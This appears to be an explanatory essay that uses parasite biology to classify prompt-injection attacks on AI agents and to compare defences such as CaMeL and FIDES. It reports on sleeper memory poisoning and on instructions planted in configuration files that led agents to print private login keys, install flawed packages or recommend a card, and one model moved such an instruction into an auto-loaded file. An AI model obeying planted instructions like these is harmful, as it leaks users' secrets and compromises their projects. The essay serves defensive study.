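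In *Expression of trematode-induced zombie-ant behavior is strongly associated with temperature*, Gasque and Fredensborg (2023) counted biting ants around four anthills in a Danish forest on 13 days spread over a year. They recorded 1,264 ants and glued numbered tags to 172 of them. Temperature was by far the best predictor of biting. In their main model, each extra degree Celsius lowered an infected ant's odds of biting by about 10%, and time of day had no significant effect once the model included temperature. Tagged ants let go and clamped on again several times on warm days, while up to a third of the ants stayed attached from morning to evening on cool autumn days.

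A field study can't prove that temperature is the cause, but an earlier laboratory experiment found the same relationship. How temperature produces the bite remains unknown. Gasque and Fredensborg suggest that the trigger helps the fluke by putting the ant on the grass when deer and other grazing animals are likely to be feeding, and by taking it out of the midday heat, which could kill both ant and fluke.

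A later request from the user usually triggers a delayed injection. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) describes an attack it calls sleeper memory poisoning, in which a document or other outside content makes an assistant store a false memory about the user. Nothing harmful happens until a later conversation, when the assistant retrieves the memory and acts on it, even though the document is no longer in the context. The attack could plant memories in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) cites a 2025 attack on Gemini's memory by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, which used "delayed tool invocation", meaning that the agent calls a tool some time after it reads the instruction to do so.

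Malware that waits for a date or an event is decades old, but the fluke is still a useful example of how to look for a trigger. An observer who visited the anthill only at noon in August would have seen ants behaving normally. Similarly, a developer who shows an agent a poisoned document and checks only its next action would miss a sleeper attack. The better test is to give the agent many different tasks in later sessions, changing one condition at a time, as the Danish study did statistically.

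### How long does it last?

Most injections end with the session, but one stored in a memory or configuration file can affect the agent again whenever it loads the file. *Toxoplasma* is a rough counterpart, because it can remain in a host's brain as cysts long after the initial infection.

Gadgil and colleagues studied what happens once an injection is in such a file. They created a workspace for a fictional software engineer and planted one of three instructions in it. The first told the agent to include, in every new Python file, code that reads and prints the user's private login key, supposedly for a licence audit. The second told it to install an old version of a software package with known security flaws. The third told it to recommend a particular credit card whenever the user asked about money. Each instruction was in a file where a user could plausibly have written it. The researchers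 then gave the agent ordinary tasks, with ten trials for each combination of model and attack.

| Model | Prints the login key | Installs the flawed package | Recommends the card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80% | 100% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30% | 0% | 40% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 80% | 100% |

The zero for GPT-5.2 in the middle column is misleading, because the model accepted the instruction as genuine even though it didn't run the installation. In some trials it moved the instruction into the main configuration file, which loads automatically, and told the user to install the package.

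In another experiment, the researchers ran the attack, then an unrelated session, and then a second task in which the same instruction could take effect. With Haiku, the attack on the login key succeeded 60% of the time on the first task and every time on the second. By the second task, the project contained malicious code that Haiku had written earlier, and the researchers think this made the instruction look like normal practice. Success rates can fall for reasons unrelated to safety. Haiku installed the flawed package 80% of the time on the first task but only 10% on the second, because the package was already there.

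The most important finding is that whether an agent obeys an injection is separate from whether it leaves the injection in place. Opus never printed the login key, but the instruction was still in the file at the end of every trial. It typically warned the user that the instruction was suspicious and let them decide whether to delete it. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 usually replaced the instruction with a security rule. Opus's caution is reasonable, since an agent that freely deletes parts of its user's files could also do harm. But if the user switches to a cheaper model when their allowance runs low, that model will read the instruction too.

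In biological terms, Opus is a carrier. A carrier shows no symptoms but can still pass an infection on, so doctors test for the infection as well as the illness. Similarly, a low attack success rate is not enough for an agent, and developers also need to measure how often the planted text survives. Gadgil and colleagues reached the same conclusion without the comparison to carriers, but many tests of prompt injection still report only whether the agent obeyed.

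It is less clear how easily attackers can get text into these files. Gadgil and colleagues planted the text themselves, and say that their early attempts to use outside content to make the agents plant it did not easily succeed. *Hidden in Memory* reports more success with chat assistants, which routinely store memories about the user. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and Minnich (2026) tested five memory systems in tasks that ran over several sessions. Attackers could poison all five systems, but the effect on the agent's later behaviour varied considerably. According to *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, defences designed for ordinary prompt injection only partly cover memory poisoning.

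### The classification in one table

| Question | Possible answers | Biological case | Documented attack | What the biology adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where does it enter? | Tool result, tool description, skill or configuration file, memory | Caterpillar swallows a virus with its food | Tool poisoning through a tool's description | Nothing beyond a new label |
| How does it pass as legitimate? | Forged role, claimed authority, apparent step of the task | Intruders in ant nests forge an identity; cuckoo chicks forge a need | A tool result that poses as the user; a false error message | A distinction that affects which checks can work |
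| What does it change? | Goal, choice of tool, one argument | Warbler feeds the wrong chick | Parameter poisoning | An illustration only |
| When does it act? | At once, or on a trigger | Fluke-infected ants bite in the cool and let go in the heat | Sleeper memory poisoning | A way to search for triggers |
| How long does it last? | One turn, one session, many sessions | *Toxoplasma* cysts | Instructions planted in memory and configuration files | The idea of a carrier |

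The fake documentation page with the $3 licence key enters through a tool result and is disguised as a step in the task. It adds a payment to what the agent does, takes effect immediately and lasts only for the session. The attack on the login key enters through a configuration file, cites an audit as its authority, takes effect when the agent writes Python and lasts until someone deletes it. Cleaning up web pages would help only against the fake documentation.

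### Comparison with an existing survey

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, reviewed 78 papers and sorted attacks by how the attacker produces the text. In 23 of the 37 papers on attacks, people or language models wrote it using rules of thumb, or hid it in an unusual format. In the other 14, an algorithm searched for wording that worked. (Surveys can also sort more broadly: Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents security duality*, divide threats by whether they come from inside the agent, from outside or from its interactions.)

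Sorting attacks by how they are produced helps developers judge how strong their tests are. Wang, Li and colleagues found that most evaluations of defences still rely on hand-written attacks, so the defences may look better than they are. The five questions can't separate hand-written attacks from automated ones, because an attacker could produce the same parameter poisoning either way. However, the survey's main table has no column for when an attack acts or how long it lasts, so a thorough test would use both schemes.

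The survey also introduces a benchmark, AgentPI, whose results support classifying attacks by what they change. Its tasks require the agent to act on what it reads, for example by choosing a course of action depending on whether a weather report indicates rain or sun. The researchers tested eight defences with GPT-4o-mini. The stronger ones, such as Progent and MELON, stopped almost all attacks that switched the tool, but did little against attacks that changed an argument, faked the condition for a decision or disrupted a calculation. These defences check whether an action is allowed, which it usually is in such attacks.

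AgentPI also exposes a gap in the five questions. A false weather report contains no instruction and leaves the user's goal unchanged. The classification can record only the result (a wrong tool or a wrong argument), not that the agent reasoned correctly from a false fact. A defender would want to know this, because the remedy is to check the fact against another source.

### Hard cases

**A planted request that fits the user's goal.** A user who asks a coding agent to add a feature presumably wants it to install whatever the project needs. The instruction to install the flawed package looked like part of that work, and Opus followed it in 90% of trials, though it refused every time to print the login key. The two instructions were in different files, so their rates aren't strictly comparable, but the attack that looked like routine work was clearly more dangerous for this model. In the one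 trial where Opus refused to install the package, it had recognised that this version had known flaws.

This case fits the classification reasonably well. The text passes as a step of the task and changes one argument, the version number. But the classification gives no way to tell whether an instruction like this is an attack. An honest colleague might have written the same words, as with the instruction to delete a file that Siu and colleagues discuss.

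AgentPI includes an even harder version, in which the user tells the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. This authorises the agent to act on what the file says, but presumably not to send the user's passwords to a stranger. Any defence therefore depends on a guess about which instructions the user meant to allow.

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the invoices that the finance manager has approved, and the manager emails to approve one. The email enters through a tool result, invokes the manager's authority, causes a payment and takes effect immediately. The answers to the five questions would be the same for a forged approval, so the questions can be used to describe attacks but not to detect them. A filter that blocked everything matching this description would also block the user's task.

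The warbler has the same problem, since its own chicks beg too. For agents, the authority relation by Wang, Ma and colleagues partly solves it. For this task, the manager's email may determine whether the invoice is approved, but the account to pay should come from the supplier's record. If the user had asked only for a summary of the day's mail, the same email would have no authority over payments. This resembles contextual integrity, the principle that the proper use of information depends on the setting it came from. The agent still needs some way to confirm that the manager sent the email, such as an approval system that outsiders can't write to.

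**Two injections that conflict.** An agent that reads many web pages could encounter two attackers who want different things. Parasites with conflicting interests regularly share a host, and Hafer and Milinski (2015) created this situation in the laboratory for *When parasites disagree*. The tapeworm *Schistocephalus solidus* lives first in a copepod, a tiny crustacean, and then in a stickleback. A young larva would die if a fish ate the copepod, so it makes the copepod less active and less likely to attract a predator. Once the larva is ready to infect a fish, the copepod becomes more active again.

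The researchers infected copepods with one larva and, a week later, with another. For several days the older larva was ready to move to its next host and the younger was not. During that time, these copepods behaved like those that carried only the older larva. If both larvae had influenced the copepod as they did when alone, its activity should have been between that of copepods with only the older larva and that of copepods with only the younger. The result was the same when the researchers added two younger larvae, which together were about as large as the older one. They conclude that the older larva sabotages the younger one's manipulation, though they don't know how. The groups were small (18 copepods carried one larva of each age in the first experiment), so the researchers could have missed a weak effect of the younger larva.

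One parasite doesn't always fully suppress another's manipulation of the host. *Inter- and intraspecific conflicts between parasites over host manipulation* (2016) paired the tapeworm with a roundworm. A roundworm that was ready to move to its next host completely suppressed a younger tapeworm's manipulation, but a tapeworm that was ready to move suppressed a younger roundworm's manipulation only partly.

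In the nearest experiment with agents, Gadgil and colleagues planted two different instructions in successive sessions. The instructions didn't contradict each other, but one still affected the other. The instruction to install the flawed package succeeded in 70% of trials with Opus and 50% with GPT-5.5 when it came first, but never with either model when it came after the attack on the login key. The researchers suggest that the obvious attack made the models more suspicious of everything else. If so, recognising an attack didn't always have this effect, because Opus also recognised the credit-card instruction as an attack but still installed the package afterwards in 70% of trials. Another possibility is that the instruction about the login key was still in the coding project's main file, so Opus read it again shortly before it read the one about the package.

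The first injection set off a defence in the agent that worked against the second attacker. The first injection didn't suppress the second directly, so this isn't sabotage in Hafer and Milinski's sense. They also mention a closer parallel: copepods that have already had one tapeworm are less susceptible to a closely related one.

Nobody in this work has tested two injections that demand incompatible actions, such as payments from the same balance to different accounts. The copepod experiments suggest varying the order and number of the injections separately, to find out whether an attacker gains more by arriving first or by repeating the request. They also showed that one parasite can win outright, but a similar result would be less informative for agents. Copepods can be more or less active, so their parasites could have produced a compromise, whereas an agent that has to enter one account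 number can't compromise.

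## How hosts defend themselves against manipulation

Natural selection should favour hosts that are hard to manipulate, but there is little direct evidence that it does. Immunologists study how hosts kill parasites, but few biologists have asked how a host might keep control of its behaviour while the parasite is still alive.

### Del Giudice's four countermeasures

In *Invisible Designers*, Del Giudice (2019) argues that parasites have attacked nervous systems for so long that they must have influenced how brains evolved. He identifies four kinds of defence that hosts might have evolved.

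A host can restrict access to its brain. The blood-brain barrier does this, and losing a molecule that parasites use to enter cells might do it too. Many vertebrates have a sugar called Neu5Gc on cells throughout the body but almost none in the brain. Some bacterial toxins attach to this sugar, and there is evidence that having so little of it protects the brain from them.

A host can also force a parasite to use more resources on manipulation. If the host's nerve cells respond only to large amounts of a chemical messenger, a parasite has to produce more of it. The host does too, but it is usually much bigger, so this takes a smaller share of its resources. A messenger that is toxic to make would also deter parasites. Del Giudice's best candidate is dopamine, which breaks down into compounds that damage proteins and DNA, and which few microbes can make. Most parasites, however, get the host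 to produce the messenger instead of making their own. The jewel wasp is an exception whose venom contains dopamine or something like it. Del Giudice suggests she can spare the resources because she isn't much smaller than her host, a cockroach.

The third kind of defence is to make internal signals more complex. In the roundworm *C. elegans*, egg laying depends on serotonin and a second messenger acting together, so a parasite would need to supply the right combination to control it. In a mathematical model that Del Giudice cites, the time a parasite needs to break a signalling code rises steeply with the code's complexity, in some cases exponentially. The model dealt with signals within the immune system, but he argues that the same logic applies to brains.

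Finally, a host can have robust behaviour, which still works when a parasite interferes with part of the system. *C. elegans* has three types of nerve cell that help it avoid heat, and it can lose one type and still avoid harm. Robustness can also be active. Del Giudice suggests that a sick animal's lethargy might sometimes be a defence, because a parasite can't easily make a lethargic host travel to a new habitat.

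These mechanisms exist, but the claim that they evolved as defences against manipulation is mostly conjecture. Del Giudice acknowledges this and presents them as candidates for further study. Spare nerve cells also protect an animal from injury and harmful mutations, and a complex signal may allow finer control. Parts of the theory would be hard to refute. If parasites no longer attack in a certain way, that may be because the defence worked. If the defence is missing, natural selection may have removed it once it was no longer needed.

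The closest thing to an experimental test comes from computer programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete. In *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* (2014), the most complex function evolved in 17 of 50 host populations with parasites and in none of those without. When the researchers removed the parasites halfway through, the hosts ended up less complex than those that kept their parasites, but more complex than those that never had any. This supports the idea that parasites can drive complexity and that some of it can outlast them. But the programs have no brains, and the tasks they performed became more complex, not their internal signals.

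Del Giudice also points out that the most striking manipulations occur in small animals such as ants and snails, whose brains are too small to support elaborate defences. This fits the theory, but large animals differ from ants in many other ways. He acknowledges that rabies is hard for the theory to explain, because the virus produces a coordinated set of behaviours even in people.

Another limitation is that the theory covers only parasites that act on the brain and hormones. Del Giudice deliberately leaves out cuckoos and the intruders in ant nests, which are the closest parallels to prompt injection.

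### Cockroaches that fight back

The best observations of a host defending itself come from *How Not to Be Turned into a Zombie* (2018), for which Catania filmed jewel wasps attacking cockroaches in a small chamber. According to Science News' *How roaches fight off wasps that turn their victims into zombies*, the cockroach didn't seem to notice the wasp in time in 28 of the 55 attacks. In those attacks, the wasp took about 11 seconds on average to approach and subdue it.

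Langley (2018), in *Meet the karate cockroach and other hard-kicking animals*, reports that 63% of the adult cockroaches that defended themselves against the wasp avoided being stung for three minutes, compared with 14% of the cockroaches that didn't defend themselves.

The cockroach first rises on straightened legs, which lifts its neck out of the wasp's reach and surrounds its body with spines. It then kicks at the wasp's head with a spiny hind leg. In *The Epic, Absurdly Complex Battle between a Zombie Maker and Its Victim* (2021), Catania writes that wasps always came back after one kick but usually gave up after several. Running away doesn't work, because the wasp can fly. Once she has grabbed the cockroach, she can usually deliver the first sting within about a second. The cockroach can still push the stinger away with its legs, stab her with its spines or bite her abdomen while she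 stings its brain, but fighting from the start was the most successful strategy.

The difference between 63% and 14% probably exaggerates how much fighting helped. Catania didn't decide which cockroaches would fight, and those that did had also noticed the wasp early and may have been stronger. More cockroaches might also have been stung without the three-minute limit, although he thinks a wasp in the wild would probably have given up by then.

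All of these defences act before the venom takes effect, and after that the cockroach's survival depends mainly on luck. The larva can feed through only one soft patch, and if the egg is a fraction of a millimetre out of place, the larva dies and the cockroach recovers in about a week. Folding a middle leg would hide this patch from the wasp, but her sting to the nerve centre controlling the leg makes it extend. The films therefore show that cockroaches can prevent manipulation, but not that their brains have evolved to resist it.

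### Selecting copepods for resistance

Hafer-Hahmann (2019), in *Behavior out of control*, tested whether hosts can evolve resistance to manipulation by a parasite already inside them. She used copepods infected with the tapeworm *Schistocephalus solidus*, which first lowers and later raises its host's activity.

To measure activity, she dropped each copepod's container by about 3 mm to imitate a predator's attack, then recorded how much of the next 90 seconds the animal spent moving. Each copepod's manipulation score was its average activity on days 13 to 15 after infection minus its average on days 6 to 8. She bred one line from the males with the highest scores, another from those with the lowest and a third from males chosen at random. She continued this for three generations and did not select the females. The tapeworms came from the same unselected families every time, so only the hosts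 could evolve.

As expected, copepods in the line bred for susceptibility had higher scores than those in the line bred for resistance (p = 0.02), although neither line differed clearly from the random one. But the susceptible line was also more active whether or not the animals were infected, so much of the change was in baseline activity.

For example, suppose a young tapeworm makes every copepod move only 10% of the time, and an older one lets activity return to normal. If each copepod's score is the difference between the two periods, one that normally moves 60% of the time would score 50, and one that normally moves 40% of the time would score 30. Breeding from the lowest scorers would produce sluggish copepods that were no better at resisting the tapeworm. Hafer-Hahmann had used this difference to avoid selecting for general activity, but young tapeworms seem to have suppressed activity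 to much the same level however active the copepod normally was.

Hafer-Hahmann ran a similar experiment in which she selected the tapeworms instead, and manipulation changed within a few generations. This suggests that the parasite can adapt faster than its host, but three generations is a short time, and each breeding group had at most ten males. She thinks true resistance might evolve eventually, and there is some evidence of it in nature. Gammarids from populations that had lived alongside a manipulative worm were less affected by it than those from a population that had not.

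Tests of AI agents can go wrong in the same way if a defence lowers the attack success rate by making the agent do less. Hafer-Hahmann could see the problem only because she had also measured uninfected copepods, which is like measuring an agent's utility when it is not under attack.

### Why so many hosts are poorly defended

In *Arms races between and within species* (1979), Dawkins and Krebs proposed the life-dinner principle, which says that the side that stands to lose more should be under stronger selection and so evolve faster. A rabbit runs for its life, while the fox runs only for its dinner. With parasites, the principle often works against the host, because a parasite that fails to overcome its host generally dies, while a host that loses generally just has fewer offspring (Frozen Evolution, *Life-dinner principle*).

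The jewel wasp is different, because a cockroach that loses dies, while a wasp that loses can look for another cockroach. The cockroach should therefore have the advantage under the life-dinner principle. But *Asymmetry in host and parasitoid diffuse coevolution* notes that every parasitoid has to overcome a host's defences, while many hosts never meet a parasitoid. This is the rare-enemy effect, in which an enemy that most individuals never encounter puts little pressure on the species to evolve a defence.

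McLean, Herberstein and Kokko (2024), in *Asymmetric arms races between predators and prey*, worked out when each effect wins. In their first model, selection is stronger on the prey only if

b < (ap)² × (N_pred / N_prey) × (μ_pred / μ_prey)

Here, a is the number of attacks each predator makes per unit of time, and p is the share that succeed. N_pred and N_prey are the numbers of predators and prey, and μ_pred and μ_prey are their death rates from other causes. A predator's death rate from hunger is b/(ap), where b measures how badly failed hunts affect it.

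Suppose each predator attacks once per unit of time, half the attacks succeed, and both species die of other causes at the same rate. With equal numbers of predators and prey, selection is stronger on the prey if b is below 0.25. With 100 prey for every predator, b has to be below 0.0025, so hunger would have to have almost no effect on the predators. Since prey usually outnumber their predators, the rare-enemy effect often outweighs the life-dinner principle. In a second model, in which both sides evolve their running speed, predators sometimes became so good that almost every attack succeeded, but prey never became nearly as good at escaping.

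These are models of predators, but McLean and colleagues expect relative numbers to matter for parasites too. The copepods may be an example. *S. solidus* seems to be uncommon in wild copepods, so most of them would gain nothing from resisting it.

Defences also burden the host, whether or not a parasite attacks. Del Giudice notes that tighter control of a signalling system makes it less flexible, and that extra components create new ways for it to fail. A host that evolves to compensate for a common parasite may behave badly when the parasite is absent. Among ants, a defence that saves one worker may burden the colony more than it helps, because most workers don't breed.

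Some hosts may be unable to remove a weakness that parasites exploit without losing something useful. Starks suggests that parasitised paper wasps desert their nests because of a general response to injury. If so, natural selection will preserve that response as long as it helps injured wasps often enough, even though a parasite sometimes benefits.

AI agents probably face something like the rare-enemy effect. Most of the text they read is harmless, so training that rewards them for completing ordinary tasks does little to teach them to guard against attacks. But developers can add as many attacks to the training as they like, whereas a species can adapt only to the parasites it meets.

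### Resistance and tolerance

Resistance reduces an infection or its control over the host, while tolerance reduces the harm the infection does. A cockroach that kicks away a parasitic wasp is resisting. An ant colony that keeps growing after losing a few workers to a fluke is tolerating the parasite, even though the infected ants are not.

Some of the robustness that Del Giudice describes as damage control is resistance, although damage control sounds like tolerance. If a host's brain detects an abnormal signal and corrects it, the parasite loses some control. The copepods bred for low scores are harder to classify. Selection didn't affect how often the tapeworms infected them or how large the tapeworms grew, so the copepods weren't resisting the infection itself. Being less active might have made them less likely to be eaten, which would be a form of tolerance, but Hafer-Hahmann didn't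 test this with real predators.

For an agent, the distinction can be written as a simple calculation:

expected loss = number of attempts × attack success rate × average loss per success

If an attacker sends 1,000 emails with a 0.5% success rate and each success costs the user $200, the expected loss is $1,000. Halving the success rate (resistance) would reduce this to $500, and so would a payment limit that halved the average loss per success (tolerance). A test that measures only the attack success rate would not show the benefit of the payment limit.

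Tolerance also matters because removing an infection may not undo its effects. In *Laser-based selective killing of a manipulative parasite reveals partial reversibility* (2024), researchers killed a manipulative parasite inside its host, but the host only partly returned to normal. Similarly, deleting an injection from an agent's memory won't recover a payment the agent has sent or remove malicious code it has written.

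### Four families of engineering defence

Host defences suggest four families of defence for agents:

- **Barriers** keep untrusted content away from the part of the system that makes decisions, much as the blood-brain barrier keeps many substances out of the brain.
- **Recognition** distinguishes forged messages from genuine ones, as some birds do when they use the markings on their own eggs to spot a cuckoo's.
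- **Learned immunity** uses past attacks to prepare for new ones, like the adaptive immune system after an infection.
- **Limits on damage and spread** make successful attacks less costly and stop them from reaching other agents, as hygiene does in an ant colony.

This grouping is new and meant for sorting software defences, and it doesn't match Del Giudice's four countermeasures one for one. Barriers correspond closely to restricting access, and limits on damage overlap with robustness. Recognition is related to complex signals, which are harder to forge, but it also draws on examples from birds and ants, which he left out. Learned immunity has no direct equivalent because he was interested in how hosts counter manipulation, not how they kill parasites. His remaining countermeasure, making manipulation take more of the parasite's resources, doesn't need its own group, since any defence that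 makes more attacks fail also makes each success take more effort.

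## Barriers between untrusted content and decisions

A useful barrier has to let through what the brain or the agent needs, and an attacker can try to use anything it lets through.

### The blood-brain barrier

The cells lining the brain's blood vessels form the blood-brain barrier. Tight junctions seal the gaps between these cells, so most molecules can't pass between them. The cells carry in the glucose, amino acids and ions the brain needs from the blood, and keep out toxins, microbes and chemical messengers that would disturb nerve cells. *Neurological manifestations of SARS-CoV-2*, a review, calls the barrier's protection "effective but incomplete".

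Microbes cross the blood-brain barrier in three ways, according to *Pathogens infecting the central nervous system*. Some attach to the barrier's cells, which swallow them and release them on the other side. Some loosen the junctions between the cells and pass through, and others travel inside immune cells that can cross. *An original infection model identifies host lipoprotein import as a route* reports that the bacterium group B streptococcus crosses the barrier in fruit flies by using a surface protein to attach to a receptor that normally takes up fat-carrying particles. The bacterium needed the same protein to cross in mice.

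Some parasites go around the blood-brain barrier. A few small regions of the brain lack it, and *Circumventricular Organs and Parasite Neurotropism* argues that researchers have neglected these regions as a way in for parasites such as *Trypanosoma brucei*, which causes sleeping sickness. The jewel wasp pushes her stinger through the barrier. Other parasites may affect the brain without entering it. Malaria parasites trapped in the brain's blood vessels can inflame the tissue around them, and *Ophiocordyceps* changes an ant's behaviour from outside its brain.

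Parasites can also make the blood–brain barrier leakier, as Loira, Arroz‐Madeira and colleagues (2025) describe in *Mechanisms of parasite‐mediated disruption of brain vessels*. Much about how they do this is still unknown, partly because the barrier is hard to alter in a living animal, according to *Leveraging microphysiological systems to expedite understanding of host–parasite interactions*. Most of this evidence is about infection rather than manipulation. It shows how a selective barrier can fail, but not whether the blood–brain barrier evolved to keep hosts in control of their behaviour.

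### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

An email assistant also has to take in material from outside. In 2023 Willison proposed dividing its work between two language models, so that the one choosing the actions never reads the emails. Google DeepMind's CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, combines this division with a record of where every piece of data came from. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

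1. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a plan, in the form of a short program in a restricted version of Python. It has not seen any emails or web pages.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls. It stores the results in variables that the privileged model doesn't read.
3. When the program needs something from an untrusted text, such as a name or a summary, it calls a quarantined model. This model reads the text but has no tools. Its answer goes into another variable.
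4. The interpreter records the sources of each value and who may read it. Before every tool call, it applies a policy, a fixed rule that allows or refuses the call on the basis of these records.

The fake marketing email described earlier told an assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. Under CaMeL, the privileged model's program would fetch the unread messages, have the quarantined model summarise the urgent ones and show the user the result. The program contains no call that marks a message as read, and the quarantined model can't make one, so that part of the attack fails. But the quarantined model still reads the fake email, and it may still leave the deadline out of the summary.

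Separating the models isn't enough when the user wants an action. Suppose the user asks the assistant to send Bob some meeting notes, and Bob's address is in one of the user's emails. A planted email could make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead, and the program would then try to send the notes there. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) works through a similar case and shows that the address keeps its untrusted label until the policy check. The policy can then refuse the call, or CaMeL can ask the user to confirm it, as *PolicySniff* (2026) notes.

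The label would be the same if the quarantined model had extracted Bob's real address. CaMeL records that the address came from an email, but not whether it is correct, so a strict policy blocks the correct address too.

### How FIDES uses labels

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) introduces FIDES, a system that keeps the ordinary agent loop, in which the model chooses one step at a time and doesn't have to write the whole program first. FIDES gives every piece of data an integrity label, either trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label listing the people who may read it.

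When the agent combines data, the result is untrusted if any part of it was, and its readers are the people who could read every part. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, the readers of a text based on both are

{Ana, Ben, Carla} ∩ {Ben, Carla, Dev} = {Ben, Carla}.

A fixed program checks the labels before each tool call. One rule allows an action with consequences only if the choice of tool and all its arguments are trusted. Another allows data with permitted readers *S* to go to recipients *R* only if *R* ⊆ *S*. This second rule would stop the agent from sending the combined text to Dev. Developers can loosen the first rule for particular arguments, for example by requiring a trusted recipient but allowing untrusted text in the body of a message.

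With only these rules, an agent could do very little after opening its first email, because everything the model wrote next would count as untrusted. FIDES therefore hides untrusted results in variables. The model sees a variable's name and can pass the variable to another tool without reading its contents. To send a colleague a summary of three emails, the agent has a quarantined model write the summary into a variable and then sends that variable. A planted instruction might leave the summary empty but can't change who receives it.

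Sometimes an agent's next step depends on what an email says. Suppose the user wants the agent to add a meeting to the calendar if someone has asked for one by email. FIDES can limit the quarantined model to answering yes or no, and show the planning model only that answer. The answer carries one bit of information, compared with about 23 bits for the bank transfer in the earlier example. One bit can't carry a new command, although it could do harm if the question were whether to pay. The meeting's date and guests also come from the email, in a variable that the planning model never reads, so an attacker could choose them unless a rule required both to come from a trusted source.

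### Results on AgentDojo

Both systems have results on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates an office suite, a bank, a travel service and the workplace chat service Slack. It pairs user tasks, such as paying a bill saved in a file, with attacks planted in content the agent will read. *AgentDojo* (2024) introduced the benchmark with 97 user tasks and 629 attack cases, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts more than 900. Fixed checks on the simulated accounts and mailboxes determine whether an attack worked, so the result doesn't depend on a language model's judgement.

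*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites results in which no attack of the kind CaMeL is designed to stop succeeded. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks and used almost three times as many tokens as an undefended agent, which completed 84%.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o. In runs without policy checks, they counted 152 successful attacks against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. In runs with them, no attacks succeeded against either agent. The checks therefore provided the security, and hiding data in variables mainly let the agent complete more tasks with the checks on. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack.

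| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Averaged over the four settings, the checks cut the ordinary agent's utility from 84% to 42%, while FIDES achieved 50%. Its 8-point lead grew to 16 points with o1, a reasoning model, because o1 made better use of the variables. Some of the remaining failures were by design, because several banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the rules forbid.

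The counts of zero successful attacks slightly overstate the protection. Costa and colleagues labelled a field as untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's attacks used it, but a developer protecting a real mailbox has no list of attacks to work from. They also inspected the apparent successes by hand and discounted some because the policy permitted the action. They found that no attack broke the policy, which is a narrower result than finding that no attack did harm.

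### Attackers who adapt

The standard attack on AgentDojo is a fixed text, so a defence that stops it may still fail against a reworded version. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, had a language model revise the planted text over six rounds, knowing only how often each version had worked. One filter had blocked every standard attack on GPT-4o-mini, but the revised attacks got past it 28% of the time. CaMeL was the most effective of the ten defences overall, but it also reduced utility the most on four of the five models. Rewording an attack does little against CaMeL if its policies are right, because they depend on where a value came from, not on how the surrounding text is phrased.

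Ma and colleagues also found that attacks succeed more often when the user leaves more to outside content. With GPT-4o-mini and no defence, the standard attack succeeded 43% of the time when the request specified everything, 64% when details such as an account number came from a file, and 88% when the user left the choice of action to the content. Three other defences that restrict an agent's actions kept the rate at or below 11% in every group. But AgentDojo has only four tasks in the last group, and on many of these, two of the three defences let the agent read but not change anything, so they kept it safe partly by stopping it from doing the work.

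The attacker in these tests didn't know which defence it faced. Narisetty and colleagues proposed testing defences that sit outside the model against attackers who do know, but they tested only one, Progent. In Progent, a language model writes rules for the tools and arguments a task needs, and ordinary software enforces them. The model can loosen the rules after reading a tool result, so the researchers wrote injections that presented the harmful action as a routine step somebody had already approved.

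With the small model Qwen2.5-7B, the standard attack succeeded 26% of the time without a defence and 4% with Progent. The adapted attack succeeded 3% of the time. This evidence is encouraging but thin, because it comes from one handwritten attack and eight user tasks in each of three settings. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the adapted attack's friendlier wording also made the agent less likely to obey it. Progent lowered utility under attack from 45% to 27% and required about 15 times as many language model calls. The researchers work for LaunchSafe, which builds security tools of this kind, but they say the result doesn't settle the question.

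Neither study tested CaMeL or FIDES against an attacker who knew the rules and had plenty of time. Such an attacker would probably look for a harmful action that the rules allow, rather than reword the injected text.

### Tasks that need a stranger's instructions

A plan written before the agent reads anything works for "pay this bill", but not for "John emailed me about updating our repository, follow his instructions". It also fails if a shop's checkout page requires a login that the plan didn't include. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *AgentDyn* that AgentDojo hides this problem because only 6 of its 97 tasks require the agent to revise its plan. Costa and colleagues class about 20 as depending on what the agent reads, but a program with a few branches can handle some of those. AgentDojo also contains few helpful instructions from third parties, so a defence can do well by ignoring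 every instruction it finds.

AgentDyn has 60 tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life, and 560 attack cases. Every task requires the agent to change its plan and to follow at least one useful instruction from outside. The tasks take about seven steps on average, twice as many as in AgentDojo. These are the results with GPT-4o for the defences that restrict what the agent can do:

| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Attack success rate |
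|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% |
| Tool Filter | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 0.8% |

Tool Filter starts by removing tools that seem unnecessary, often including some the agent needs later. DRIFT also plans in advance but uses a language model to assess departures from the plan, and it kept the most utility of the four. Among the other defences in the study, marking untrusted text with special delimiters preserved utility but let 28% of attacks succeed, and one filter left the agent unable to complete any task. Li and colleagues considered Meta SecAlign much closer to practical use. It is a version of Llama 3.3 trained to follow the user's request and not instructions in outside data. It completed 55% of the tasks, and 9% of attacks succeeded, only slightly below the 12% for the original Llama model.

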